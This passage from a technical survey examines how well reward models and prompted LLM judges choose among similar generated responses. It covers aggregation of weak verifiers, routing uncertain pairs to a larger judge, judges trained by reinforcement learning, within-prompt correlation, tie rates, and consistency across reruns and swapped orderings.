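Labelled data would show which selectors should get more weight, but labels are expensive. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that needs very few labels to combine 33 reward models and prompted judges with up to 72 billion parameters. It converts their scores into votes of "correct" or "incorrect", drops the least informative selectors, and estimates the accuracy of the rest mainly from how often they agree.

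A simplified case shows how this is possible. Assume that selectors make independent errors and that each is equally accurate on correct and incorrect responses. If two of them have accuracies a and b, and agree on a share g of the responses, then

2g − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Suppose the first and second selectors agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. The only better-than-chance accuracies that fit all three figures are 90%, 80% and 70%, respectively. A vote of "correct" from the first selector should then multiply the odds that a response is correct by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and one from the third by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. Weaver solves a larger version of this problem and uses labels for 1% of the questions to estimate how many responses are correct overall.

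Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 responses to each question in four sets covering maths, science and general knowledge. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen answers.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First response | 68.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer among the 100 | 72.2% |
| Reward model with the highest RewardBench score | 72.7% |
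| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

Weaver achieved 82% of the gain possible with perfect selection, compared with 18% for the single reward model. But the table overstates the benefit of weighting, because the unweighted average used ten reward models while Weaver could use all 33 selectors. When both methods used the same selectors, Weaver beat the unweighted average by 2.4 to 10.1 points.

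Its main weakness is that it assumes the selectors' errors are independent. If several selectors share a bias, they agree often, and the method overestimates their accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added selector helped less than the one before, which they attribute to shared biases on hard examples. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested an older method with similar assumptions on Weaver's data, and it did worse than a plain average in seven of ten settings. Their own method, which uses no labels, first adjusts the scores to reduce the effect of shared errors. It was competitive with Weaver.

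Running 33 models on every response takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's scores. The small model kept about 98% of Weaver's performance and used 99.97% less compute for scoring. They trained and tested it on questions from the same benchmarks, so a developer with different data might need to repeat the training. They did not train a student on the answers Weaver chose.

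### Sending unfamiliar pairs to a larger judge

As with JudgeLM and GPT-4, a developer can save compute by sending the larger model only the cases the smaller model is unsure about. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, pairing a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B with DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that reasons before it answers. Their reward model, trained on about 6,800 human-labelled pairs, reads two responses together and predicts which one people would prefer.

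A reward model can be uncertain for two reasons. The responses may be almost equally good, in which case people would disagree too and a stronger judge has little to add. Or the pair may be unlike anything in the training data, and then a judge with broader knowledge could help. Xu and colleagues measured only the second kind of uncertainty. The last layer of their reward model compares its internal representation of the pair with those of the training pairs and calculates

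u = √(1 + λd)

where d grows as the pair becomes less familiar and λ is a scaling factor. If u is above a threshold, such as 1.3, DeepSeek-R1 decides which response is better or declares a tie. Otherwise the reward model's prediction stands.

For comparison, the researchers sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests whether a selector can detect small errors and ignore differences in style.

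| Benchmark | Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Unfamiliar pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

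On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 brought 86% of the benefit of sending them all. It took 609 seconds instead of 1,113, so the time fell proportionally less than the number of calls. DeepSeek-R1 also took longer on the unfamiliar pairs than on random ones.

The method can't correct an error that the reward model makes on a familiar-looking pair. In the hardest part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong response, the reward model alone was right 44.9% of the time. Sending 44% of all RM-Bench pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 65.3%, still well below the 78.9% DeepSeek-R1 achieved by judging every pair.

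Xu and colleagues also used the combined selector to train Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses and learns to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the trained model's win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone, 29.8% when about 18% of the comparisons went to DeepSeek-R1 because of uncertainty, and 28.5% when a similar number went at random. These differences may be partly chance, because the win rate fell to 26.5% when fewer comparisons went at random, and there is no obvious reason why occasional help from a better judge should do worse than none.

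### Rewarding a judge for correct verdicts

Reinforcement learning can also train the judge. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with 22,000 pairs of responses in which the researchers could assume one was better. For maths problems, the worse response had a wrong final answer. For ordinary requests, a model produced the worse response by answering a deliberately altered version of the request. This gave every pair a label without human annotation.

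During training, the judge reads a pair, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The judge makes several attempts at each pair, and training makes the attempts that score above their average more likely. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so the judge can learn any way of reasoning that leads to correct verdicts. J1 learned to set out criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck its conclusions. A stricter version gives the reward only if the judge's verdict is correct in both orders of presentation.

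The training raised Llama 3.3 70B from 85.4% to 93.3% on RewardBench. On Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, its accuracy in choosing correct answers rose from 65.7% to 72.9%, but its agreement with human votes rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%. Training on pairs with a clear error seems to have improved the judge's ability to find errors much more than its ability to predict people's preferences. DeepSeek-R1, which had no such training but is much larger, did better than J1 on both parts of that benchmark, with 76.5% on correct answers and 68.0% on human votes.

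In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) added a preparatory stage that trained the judge on about 8,700 examples of reasoning written by stronger models. They then gave the judge a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They prompted it to solve a maths or coding problem itself before comparing the responses, and to write a weighted rubric for other requests. The best version, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the best conventional reward model. Its lead came entirely from RM-Bench, where it scored 91.8% in maths, compared with a previous best of 73%. On RewardBench, it scored four points below the conventional model.

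These comparisons involve different base models and training data. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) kept both the same in *Think-J* and changed only the method. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Base model and preference data | Prompted, no training | Conventional reward model | Judge trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, HH-RLHF | 68.8% | 79.7% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 68.8% | 83.9% | 84.1% |
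| Qwen 2.5 7B, HH-RLHF | 77.5% | 79.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, HelpSteer2 | 77.5% | 77.3% | 85.3% |

The judge trained to reason scored higher overall than the conventional reward model in every comparison, by 0.2 to 8 points, though its scores come from the better of two training methods. With the Llama model and HelpSteer2, the conventional reward model did much better in the reasoning category, scoring 91.8% against 77.8%. Conventional training produced most of the improvement over prompting with the Llama model. With the Qwen model, it produced a third of the improvement on HH-RLHF and none on HelpSteer2, so learning to reason mattered much more.

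### Learning from annotators' reasons

Rewarding a judge only for its verdict gives it little guidance on which criteria to use. The judge may reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and the reward treats every word of the judgement alike. One remedy is to score the reasoning as well. *Judging the Justification* (2026) ranked sample judgements by both verdict and reasoning, with weights that always put judgements with a correct verdict above those with an incorrect one.

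In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead trained judges on an existing dataset in which annotators had explained each preference in a sentence or two. The judge writes its assessment without access to the explanation. A copy of the same model, which has access to it, then calculates what it would have been likely to write at each point in that assessment. Training moves the judge's probabilities towards the copy's, and the finished judge does not need the annotators' explanations.

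Hong and colleagues found that this signal was concentrated where the judge chose its criteria. Words naming a criterion made up 0.4% of the text but accounted for 11.1% of the total difference between the judge and the informed copy. Sometimes the explanation narrowed the copy's choice to one word, such as "correctness". At other points, it widened the choice to several suitable criteria where the judge had settled on one. The researchers suspected that the narrowing encouraged memorising particular words, so they trained only on the 30% of positions where the explanation narrowed the choice least or widened it most.

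They compared the new judge with one trained from the same 30-billion-parameter model and data by reinforcement learning that rewarded its verdicts. The new judge scored higher on RM-Bench's chat section (80.5% against 74.1%) and on factuality in RewardBench 2 (79.2% against 71.8%). The judge rewarded for verdicts scored about 3 points higher in RewardBench 2's maths domain and about 4 points higher in safety.

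Hong and colleagues also tested the judges in best-of-eight selection. A language model wrote eight responses to each creative-writing prompt, and the judge chose one through a knockout tournament of seven comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the winner with a reference response. The chosen responses won 63.2% of the time with the new judge and 55.6% with the judge trained on verdicts alone. Training on every position gave 61.2%, so most of the gain came from the explanations. The researchers reported no result for a random choice or an untrained judge, so the benefit of selection itself is unknown. They did not train a student model on the chosen responses.

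### Between a prompted judge and a trained evaluator

J1 and RM-R1 are fine-tuned judges, so they count as trained evaluators even though they explain their verdicts in words, as a prompted judge does. J1 generates about 500 tokens per comparison.

Such judges still depend on their training data. When Hong and colleagues tested the largest RM-R1 judge on five domains of RewardBench 2, it scored 69.6%. With only a prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 81.5%. A developer who chose RM-R1 for its results on the original three benchmarks could have done better with a general model.

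A general assistant can also be trained to judge, which makes the boundary between prompted models and trained evaluators less clear. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, mixed ordinary conversations into their judge's training data, and the resulting model was about as good at chat as a standard assistant of the same size. A developer who prompts a commercial model may not know whether its maker gave it similar training.

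Yu and colleagues first trained their judge to imitate GPT-4o's verdicts, keeping only those that matched the dataset's labels. They then trained it on cases that GPT-4o got wrong or judged inconsistently, so it could learn to correct some of GPT-4o's mistakes. One of their own models turned out better when trained on preferences labeled by the new judge than on preferences labeled by GPT-4o.

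## Can the selector tell similar outputs apart?

A selector can easily reject a plainly bad candidate, but best-of-n selection is usually harder because the candidates answer the same prompt and often come from the same model, so they tend to be alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured this similarity by having 25 language models each write 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests. On its similarity measure, two unrelated responses score between 0.1 and 0.2, but a model's responses to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Using several models adds less variety than one might expect. When asked for a metaphor about time, the different models mostly wrote versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

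Prompted judges often produce ties between similar candidates, which leaves the developer to choose at random. Reward models seldom produce ties, but a small difference between two rewards may be noise.

### Correlation overall and within prompts

Landesberg tested whether a prompted judge can tell similar outputs apart, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four responses of broadly similar quality. Llama 3.3 70B wrote two under the same instructions and a third under different ones, and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the fourth. The judge, which the paper names as GPT-5, scored each response from 0 to 100. Each response also had a reference label between 0 and 1.

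The usual check on a judge is the correlation between its scores (S) and the labels (O) over all responses:

r = Corr(S, O)

This figure can be high even if the judge always picks the wrong response, as in an invented example with two prompts:

| Response | Label | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, response A | 0.90 | 85 |
| Prompt 1, response B | 0.80 | 90 |
| Prompt 2, response A | 0.40 | 35 |
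| Prompt 2, response B | 0.30 | 40 |

The overall correlation is 0.96, because the judge gives much higher scores to the responses to prompt 1, which are much better. But on both prompts it prefers the worse response. The within-prompt correlation exposes this by first subtracting each prompt's average score (S̄) and average label (Ō):

r_within = Corr(S − S̄, O − Ō)

In the example, it is −1. Landesberg also reports the tie rate, the share of pairs of responses to the same prompt that receive equal scores, and recovery:

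recovery = (J − R) / (B − R)

Here J is the average label of the responses the judge picks, R is the average for random picks, and B is the average for the best response to each prompt. A recovery of 0% means the judge does no better than chance, and 100% means it always finds the best response.

Landesberg illustrates the effect of ties with four responses worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the developer picks one at random and gets 0.74 on average, so recovery is zero. If the judge ties only the best two and ranks them above the others, the average pick is worth 0.80 and recovery is about 37%. If the judge can only rule out the worst response, recovery is about 13%.

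In the full test, the correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. The judge gave equal scores to 66.5% of pairs, although only 16.1% of pairs had equal labels. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice, and recovery was 21.0%.

Most of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 81% of the variance in the labels and 74% of the variance in the scores. Some prompts produced four good responses and others four poor ones, and the judge's scores often distinguished the two groups. This is useful for comparing models or applying one cut-off to a whole dataset, but not for choosing among four responses to the same prompt.

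### How much of the loss comes from ties

A judge with a weak sense of quality would do badly even if it never gave two responses the same score. Landesberg works out how badly for an idealised case in which scores and quality both follow a normal distribution, scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their within-prompt correlation is ρ, a response's score is

S = ρO + √(1 − ρ²) · Z

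where Z is random noise. The expected quality of a response with score S is then ρS. Since scores and quality have the same distribution, the highest of n scores is on average as large as the highest of n qualities. The response with the highest score is therefore worth, on average, ρ times as much as the best response, and recovery equals ρ.

With a correlation of 0.27, recovery would be 27%, only six percentage points more than the judge achieved. This suggests that ties caused a small part of the loss and poor ordering caused the rest. But ties also lower the within-prompt correlation, so they could have caused more of the loss than this suggests.

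The judge used only about 20 of the 101 scores the scale allowed. Twenty would have been enough if it had used them evenly. In a simulation, Landesberg found that rounding continuous scores to 20 levels reduced recovery from 57.6% to 54.9%, while rounding to five levels reduced it to 40.8%. Scores spread evenly and independently over 20 levels would also tie in only 5% of pairs. The ties arose because similar responses kept receiving the same few scores.

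### Where the labels came from

Although the prompts came from Chatbot Arena, the labels do not seem to be based on human votes. Landesberg says only that the labels came with the data. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same data, with 5,000 Arena prompts and the same sources of responses. In that paper, GPT-5 supplied the reference scores and GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model, was the judge.

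Landesberg reports running GPT-5 at temperature 0, but according to the earlier paper, this setting was not available for that model, so it is unclear which model was the judge in the later study. The study measured GPT-5's agreement with itself if GPT-5 supplied both the scores and the labels, but if GPT-4.1-nano supplied the scores, it measured how well a small judge predicts a large one.

The other results fit the second explanation better. In a separate test against labels from GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1-nano had correlations of 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, close to the headline figures, but its recovery was only 2%. GPT-5's recovery was 79.8% in a test on just 40 prompts. The headline result is therefore weak evidence about GPT-5, and it shows agreement with another model's scores rather than with people's.

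The gap between the two correlations does not depend on these labels. On 512 maths problems with an answer key, Landesberg found correlations of 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts, and a recovery of 30%.

### Other judges and other candidates

Landesberg also tested five named judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tie rate | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
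| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

Every judge's correlation was lower within prompts than overall, but the differences between judges are larger than that gap. GPT-5.2 recovered more than three times as much as Llama 3.3 70B. If GPT-5 supplied the labels, some of GPT-5.2's lead may come from its similarity to that model. Even so, the table is a reason not to assume that prompted judges are generally as poor as the headline judge.

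Rescaling a judge's scores to match the labels can improve the overall correlation without improving the choice of response. When Landesberg did this for the five judges, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 points. A rescaling that preserves order cannot change which response comes first, except by chance when responses tie. Adding response length to the calculation broke many of the ties and raised recovery by 2.6 points, but lowered the share of untied pairs ranked correctly by 3.7 points.

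The choice of candidates also has a large effect on these scores. The data included a fifth response to each prompt, which a model had deliberately made unhelpful. When Landesberg added it to the candidates, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge had become no better at ranking the other four. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, where some responses are clearly wrong, recovery was 86.7%. A high benchmark score may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a selector chooses among four acceptable answers from the same model.

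Landesberg also tested that case, but on only 24 prompts. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four responses to each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the labels. The correlation was 0.70 overall and 0.29 within prompts, 69.4% of pairs tied, and recovery was 2.2%. The same judge had recovered 43.6% when the responses came from more varied sources. With so few prompts, the true recovery could be much higher than 2.2%, but this is the Landesberg test closest to what a developer does when filtering generated data.

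### Direct comparison

A judge that gives two responses the same score may still be able to tell which is better when it sees them together. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of responses by having a judge first score each response separately and then choose the better one in each pair.

| Method | Tie rate | Correct when it had a preference | Recovery, best of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
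| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which raised recovery for both methods. The clearest evidence comes from 3,662 pairs that had equal scores but different labels. When the judge compared the two responses directly, it chose one in 97.9% of these pairs, and 78.5% of its choices were right. It was right 66.3% of the time when the labels were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. The judge could evidently detect many differences that did not appear in its scores.

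This advantage disappeared when Landesberg ran a stricter test of picking the best of four responses. The judge either scored each response once or compared all six possible pairs. The comparisons took more than twice as many tokens, so Landesberg also calculated the result with only as many comparisons as could be made with the tokens used for scoring.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery from scores | Recovery from all six comparisons | Recovery from comparisons on the same budget |
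|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Both judges did better with some of the comparisons than with all of them, which is probably due to chance and shows how uncertain the figures are. The test is too small to establish that scoring is better. In a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, comparisons raised best-of-four recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons.

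The strength of the judge may explain part of the conflict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that GPT-4o judged better when comparing responses, while smaller models often did better when scoring them one at a time. That fits the poor result for GPT-4.1-mini but not the one for GPT-5, though GPT-5's scores were already good, so comparison had less to add. A developer can find out which method works better for a particular judge by trying both on a few hundred labelled prompts.

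### Trained evaluators on similar responses

Landesberg's main experiments did not include a trained reward model, so they cannot show whether one would have done better. As described earlier, Nvidia's reward model easily beat its prompted judge on hard pairs in RewardBench, but those pairs have a known right answer. On Chatbot Arena votes between similar responses, Frick and colleagues found the best reward model and the best prompted judge almost level. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used a leading reward model to choose among 100 answers and achieved only 18% of the possible gain, in the same range as Landesberg's weaker judges. The two studies used very different questions and candidate answers, so their results cannot be used to rank the methods, but a reward model can clearly also miss most of the possible gain, even without tied scores.

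Jiang and colleagues tested both kinds of selector on the same material. They took 50 open-ended requests with 15 responses each, and had 25 people rate every response from 1 to 5. They also collected 25 ratings for each of 10 pairs of responses per request, recording which response people preferred and how strongly. They then compared these judgements with the scores of six leading reward models and four judges, including GPT-4o and versions of the fine-tuned judge Prometheus. They also tested 56 ordinary language models, scoring each response by the probability the model assigned to it.

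All three groups matched the human ratings less well when the researchers kept only responses of similar quality. The researchers removed responses with unusually high or low ratings, and when responses came in pairs, they kept the pairs that people most often considered equally good. Correlations also fell on responses that people disagreed about.

Some of this fall is unavoidable, because any selector's correlation will drop when the responses differ little in quality. The average of 25 ratings is also uncertain, and that uncertainty matters more when the true differences are small. The study therefore shows that neither kind of selector is reliable on such responses, but it doesn't show that either has a special weakness there.

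If people like two responses equally, the selector doesn't need to tell them apart, because the developer loses no quality by keeping either. Jiang and colleagues are more concerned that reward models give such responses clearly different scores, which could teach a student model to prefer one kind of answer when several are equally good. Tied scores would be better in that case, though best-of-n selection would still have to pick one response.

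### Disagreement about strong answers

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) also found that three strong prompted judges scored good writing less consistently than bad. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored responses by 32 models to 100 writing tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.99, but their scores for individual responses had an average correlation of only 0.72.

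The better a model's writing, the less the judges tended to agree about it (a rank correlation of −0.51 across the 32 models). At temperature 0, the judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.81 for models without instruction training, 0.76 for models trained to reason, and 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, the highest-rated model.

These figures measure agreement between judges, not how closely the scores cluster. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 7.8 out of 10 and no other model averaged above 7, so the judges had room to give better responses higher scores. Song and colleagues believe the judges rely on polish and formatting, which are enough to identify bad writing but not to rank good writing. A smaller spread in quality among the better models would also lower the correlations, as it would in Jiang and colleagues' study.

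One case does support their explanation. Gemini gave 9.9 and Claude gave 9.3 to a model-written investor pitch for a private tutoring company in China, although a 2021 policy had banned such businesses. When the researchers had the judges list relevant background knowledge before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, but Gemini's score stayed at 9.9. The study has no human ratings, so it cannot show that this step makes judges more accurate in general.

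### Scores that bunch together

Studies of the scores themselves show bunching directly. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had several judges rate both responses in pairs where people had preferred one. On a scale of 1 to 10, the preferred responses often averaged above 8 and the rejected ones only slightly lower. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B rated the preferred response strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in only 16.9%. The paper's explanation is that most responses look good when the judge has nothing to compare them with.

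How closely the scores bunch together depends on the judge. When *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) used language models to score solutions to research-level maths problems on a scale of 1 to 10, two Qwen3 models gave scores mostly near 10, while two of OpenAI's open models spread their scores across much of the scale. The larger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, bunched its scores more than the smaller one.

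Scores can also bunch in the middle of a scale. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), language models marked essays from Brazil's national school-leaving exam. On average, they gave the weakest fifth 62 points more than human markers had, and the strongest fifth 216 points fewer. The same pattern appeared in two of four sets of English essays, was absent from one and was reversed in the other. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the judges' ratings rose by an average of only 0.29 to 0.44 levels for each one-level rise in the reference label.

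Such compression does little harm to best-of-n selection if it preserves the order of the responses, because one that scores 7.1 is still chosen over one that scores 7.0. It becomes a problem when the judge rounds both scores to 7, or when the remaining difference is smaller than the random variation in its scores. Selection by cut-off is more vulnerable, because if nearly every response scores 8 or 9, moving the cut-off by one point could change the amount of data kept from almost everything to very little.

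Judges do not necessarily use the extra values on a longer scale. Wang and colleagues found that with a scale of 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9, GPT-4o's tie rate on RewardBench rose from 17% to 20%, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 35% to 24%. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate its own responses on 13 scales. On Arena-Hard, its average score was 97.4% of the maximum on a scale of 0 to 5 and still 93.3% on a scale of 0 to 100.

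Unusual scales made the scores less stable. Across all the alternative scales, 14.2% of individual scores differed from the 0-to-5 score by more than 10 percentage points, and on a scale of 0.74 to 1.48, 24.0% did. Scores varied more on tasks that required a judgement of quality than on tasks with a checkable answer. Kim and colleagues also tested 17 judges and found that stronger ones were generally better at telling good responses from bad and less sensitive to the choice of scale.

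### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

A judge's written score leaves out how close the judge came to giving a different one. Melikidze and colleagues recovered that information in *ActiveUltraFeedback* by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of average more widely against the most likely verdict, using four judges that both scored responses and compared them. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. They counted a tie as half right, so the gain does not come only from penalizing ties, as it might have in the *ActiveUltraFeedback* comparison.

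The table shows some of their results on RewardBench.

| Judge | Method | Reasoning first | Accuracy, most likely verdict | Accuracy, average over probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Scoring | No | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | Scoring | Yes | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | Comparing | No | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o | Comparing | Yes | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Scoring | No | 72.2% | 79.3% |
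| Llama 3.1 8B | Scoring | Yes | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Comparing | No | 58.9% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Comparing | Yes | 68.9% | 74.2% |

Averaging helped scoring most when the judge did not reason first, because reasoning concentrated the probabilities, as it did in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 without reasoning and 0.04 with it.

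The probabilities helped distinguish tied responses. When two responses had the same most likely score on the nine-point scale, the one with the higher average score was the right choice 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. Landesberg also found that a judge can often choose correctly between two responses it has scored the same.

An average still discards some information. If the judge assigns all its probability to a score of 3 for one response and splits it equally between 1 and 5 for another, both responses average 3. Wang and colleagues tried subtracting a measure of how far the score might fall below its average, which would leave the first response at 3 and reduce the second to about 1.6. This improved accuracy on RewardBench by about half a point, so the simple average captures most of the benefit. Combining the average with the written score may also help.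 *JudgeMoE* (2026), a method for aggregating scores, achieved an average rank correlation of 0.26 with written scores alone, 0.31 with probability-weighted scores alone and 0.37 with both.

When a commercial service does not provide a model's probabilities, the developer can ask for several scores and average them, at a higher cost. On 500 prompts, Landesberg had the judge score each response five times. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two responses, and only when their scores were close, gave 51.0% accuracy with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20. Because accuracy rose so little, the judge must have had no useful information about which response was better in many of the ties.

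Another way to separate similar outputs is to show the judge all the candidates together. *You're Hired* (2026), which describes a system that chooses language models for a team, found that a judge gave all ten candidates 9 or 9.5 out of 10 despite visible differences in their answers. A new prompt then gave the judge up to ten transcripts side by side, told it to look for concrete differences, such as a missed case or an unsupported claim, and allowed equal scores only for answers of indistinguishable quality. This forces the judge to score differing answers differently, but checking whether the new order is right would require reference labels.

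Probabilities that improve a ranking can still be poor estimates of how likely the judge is to be right. Landesberg examined this on 490 direct comparisons. When the judge's word probabilities gave response A at least an 80% chance of being better, the average probability was 98%, but A was better in 61% of cases. When Landesberg instead asked the judge to state a probability, its answers in that range averaged 88%, and A was better in 76% of cases. A developer who wants to keep only pairs with a clear winner would do better to ask the judge to state a probability.

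## Does the selector give the same verdict twice?

A selector that can tell two responses apart may not judge them the same way every time. A prompted judge can change its verdict when it is rerun on the same text, when the two responses swap places, or when its instructions are reworded. Its verdicts can also contradict one another. Researchers test for each of these problems separately because a judge can pass one test and fail another.

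### Judging the same text again

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so a prompted judge can rate the same response differently from one run to the next. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured this by running three open models three times each on the same material with the same prompts.

The obvious measure is the share of verdicts that match, but this can be high by chance. A judge that approves 95% of examples at random, without reading them, will agree with itself 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier therefore used Krippendorff's alpha:

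α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers usually want at least 0.8. If a judge that approves 95% of examples gave matching verdicts on 92% of them, its verdicts would differ on 8% of examples, compared with 9.5% by chance. Its alpha would be 1 − 8/9.5, or only 0.16.

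The table shows each judge's alpha on two tasks. In one, the judge decided whether a summary was consistent with its article. In the other, it chose the better of two conversations or declared a tie.

| Judge | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations.

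A developer can make the verdicts repeatable by turning off the random choice of words. Haldar and Hockenmaier concluded that this makes judges less accurate, but the evidence is weak because accuracy on the summaries fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the usual variation between runs. Turning off the randomness also hides the judge's uncertainty. A judge that was almost evenly split on an example will give the same verdict every time, but that verdict is no more likely to be right.

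### Swapped order and circular preferences

Some judges favour a response because it comes first or last. The usual test is to reverse the order and count how often the preferred response changes. Many developers have the judge compare every pair in both orders, and then have to decide what to do when the verdicts conflict.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to resolve conflicts between a judge's verdicts when the order of the options is swapped. The first counts a conflict as a tie. The second adds up the probabilities the judge gives each outcome in the two orders and picks the outcome with the highest total. Suppose the judge gives A a 70% chance of being better, B 20% and a tie 10% when A comes first, but 40%, 45% and 15% when B comes first. The verdicts conflict, so the first method records a tie. The second chooses A, because the totals are 110 for A,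 65 for B and 25 for a tie.

| Judge | Correct, conflicts as ties | Correct, probabilities added | Contradictory sets, conflicts as ties | Contradictory sets, probabilities added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 72.1% | 78.9% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 81.7% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.4% | 81.6% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 81.5% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

Adding the probabilities made every judge more accurate, and the weakest judge gained the most. But the researchers counted ties as wrong, as in the *ActiveUltraFeedback* comparison, so some of the gain comes from breaking ties.

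The last two columns show how often a set of five responses contained a contradiction. Some contradictions are cycles, in which the judge prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C. In others, the judge calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but not A and C. Wang and colleagues found that most contradictions involved ties.

Contradictions involving ties are less worrying than they sound. If A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, a careful judge might call both pairs ties but still notice the larger difference between A and C. Recording conflicts as ties also makes this pattern more likely. Cycles do more damage to best-of-n selection, because no response beats all the others. In a knockout tournament among three responses that form a cycle, the winner is always the one that sits out the first match.

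Larger judges were not always more consistent, and neither were judges trained to reason. GPT-4o contradicted itself more often than Llama 3.1 70B. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contradicted itself in 64.0% of sets, compared with 37.0% for the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on maths damaged the reasoning version's ability to judge, but they tested only this pair of models.

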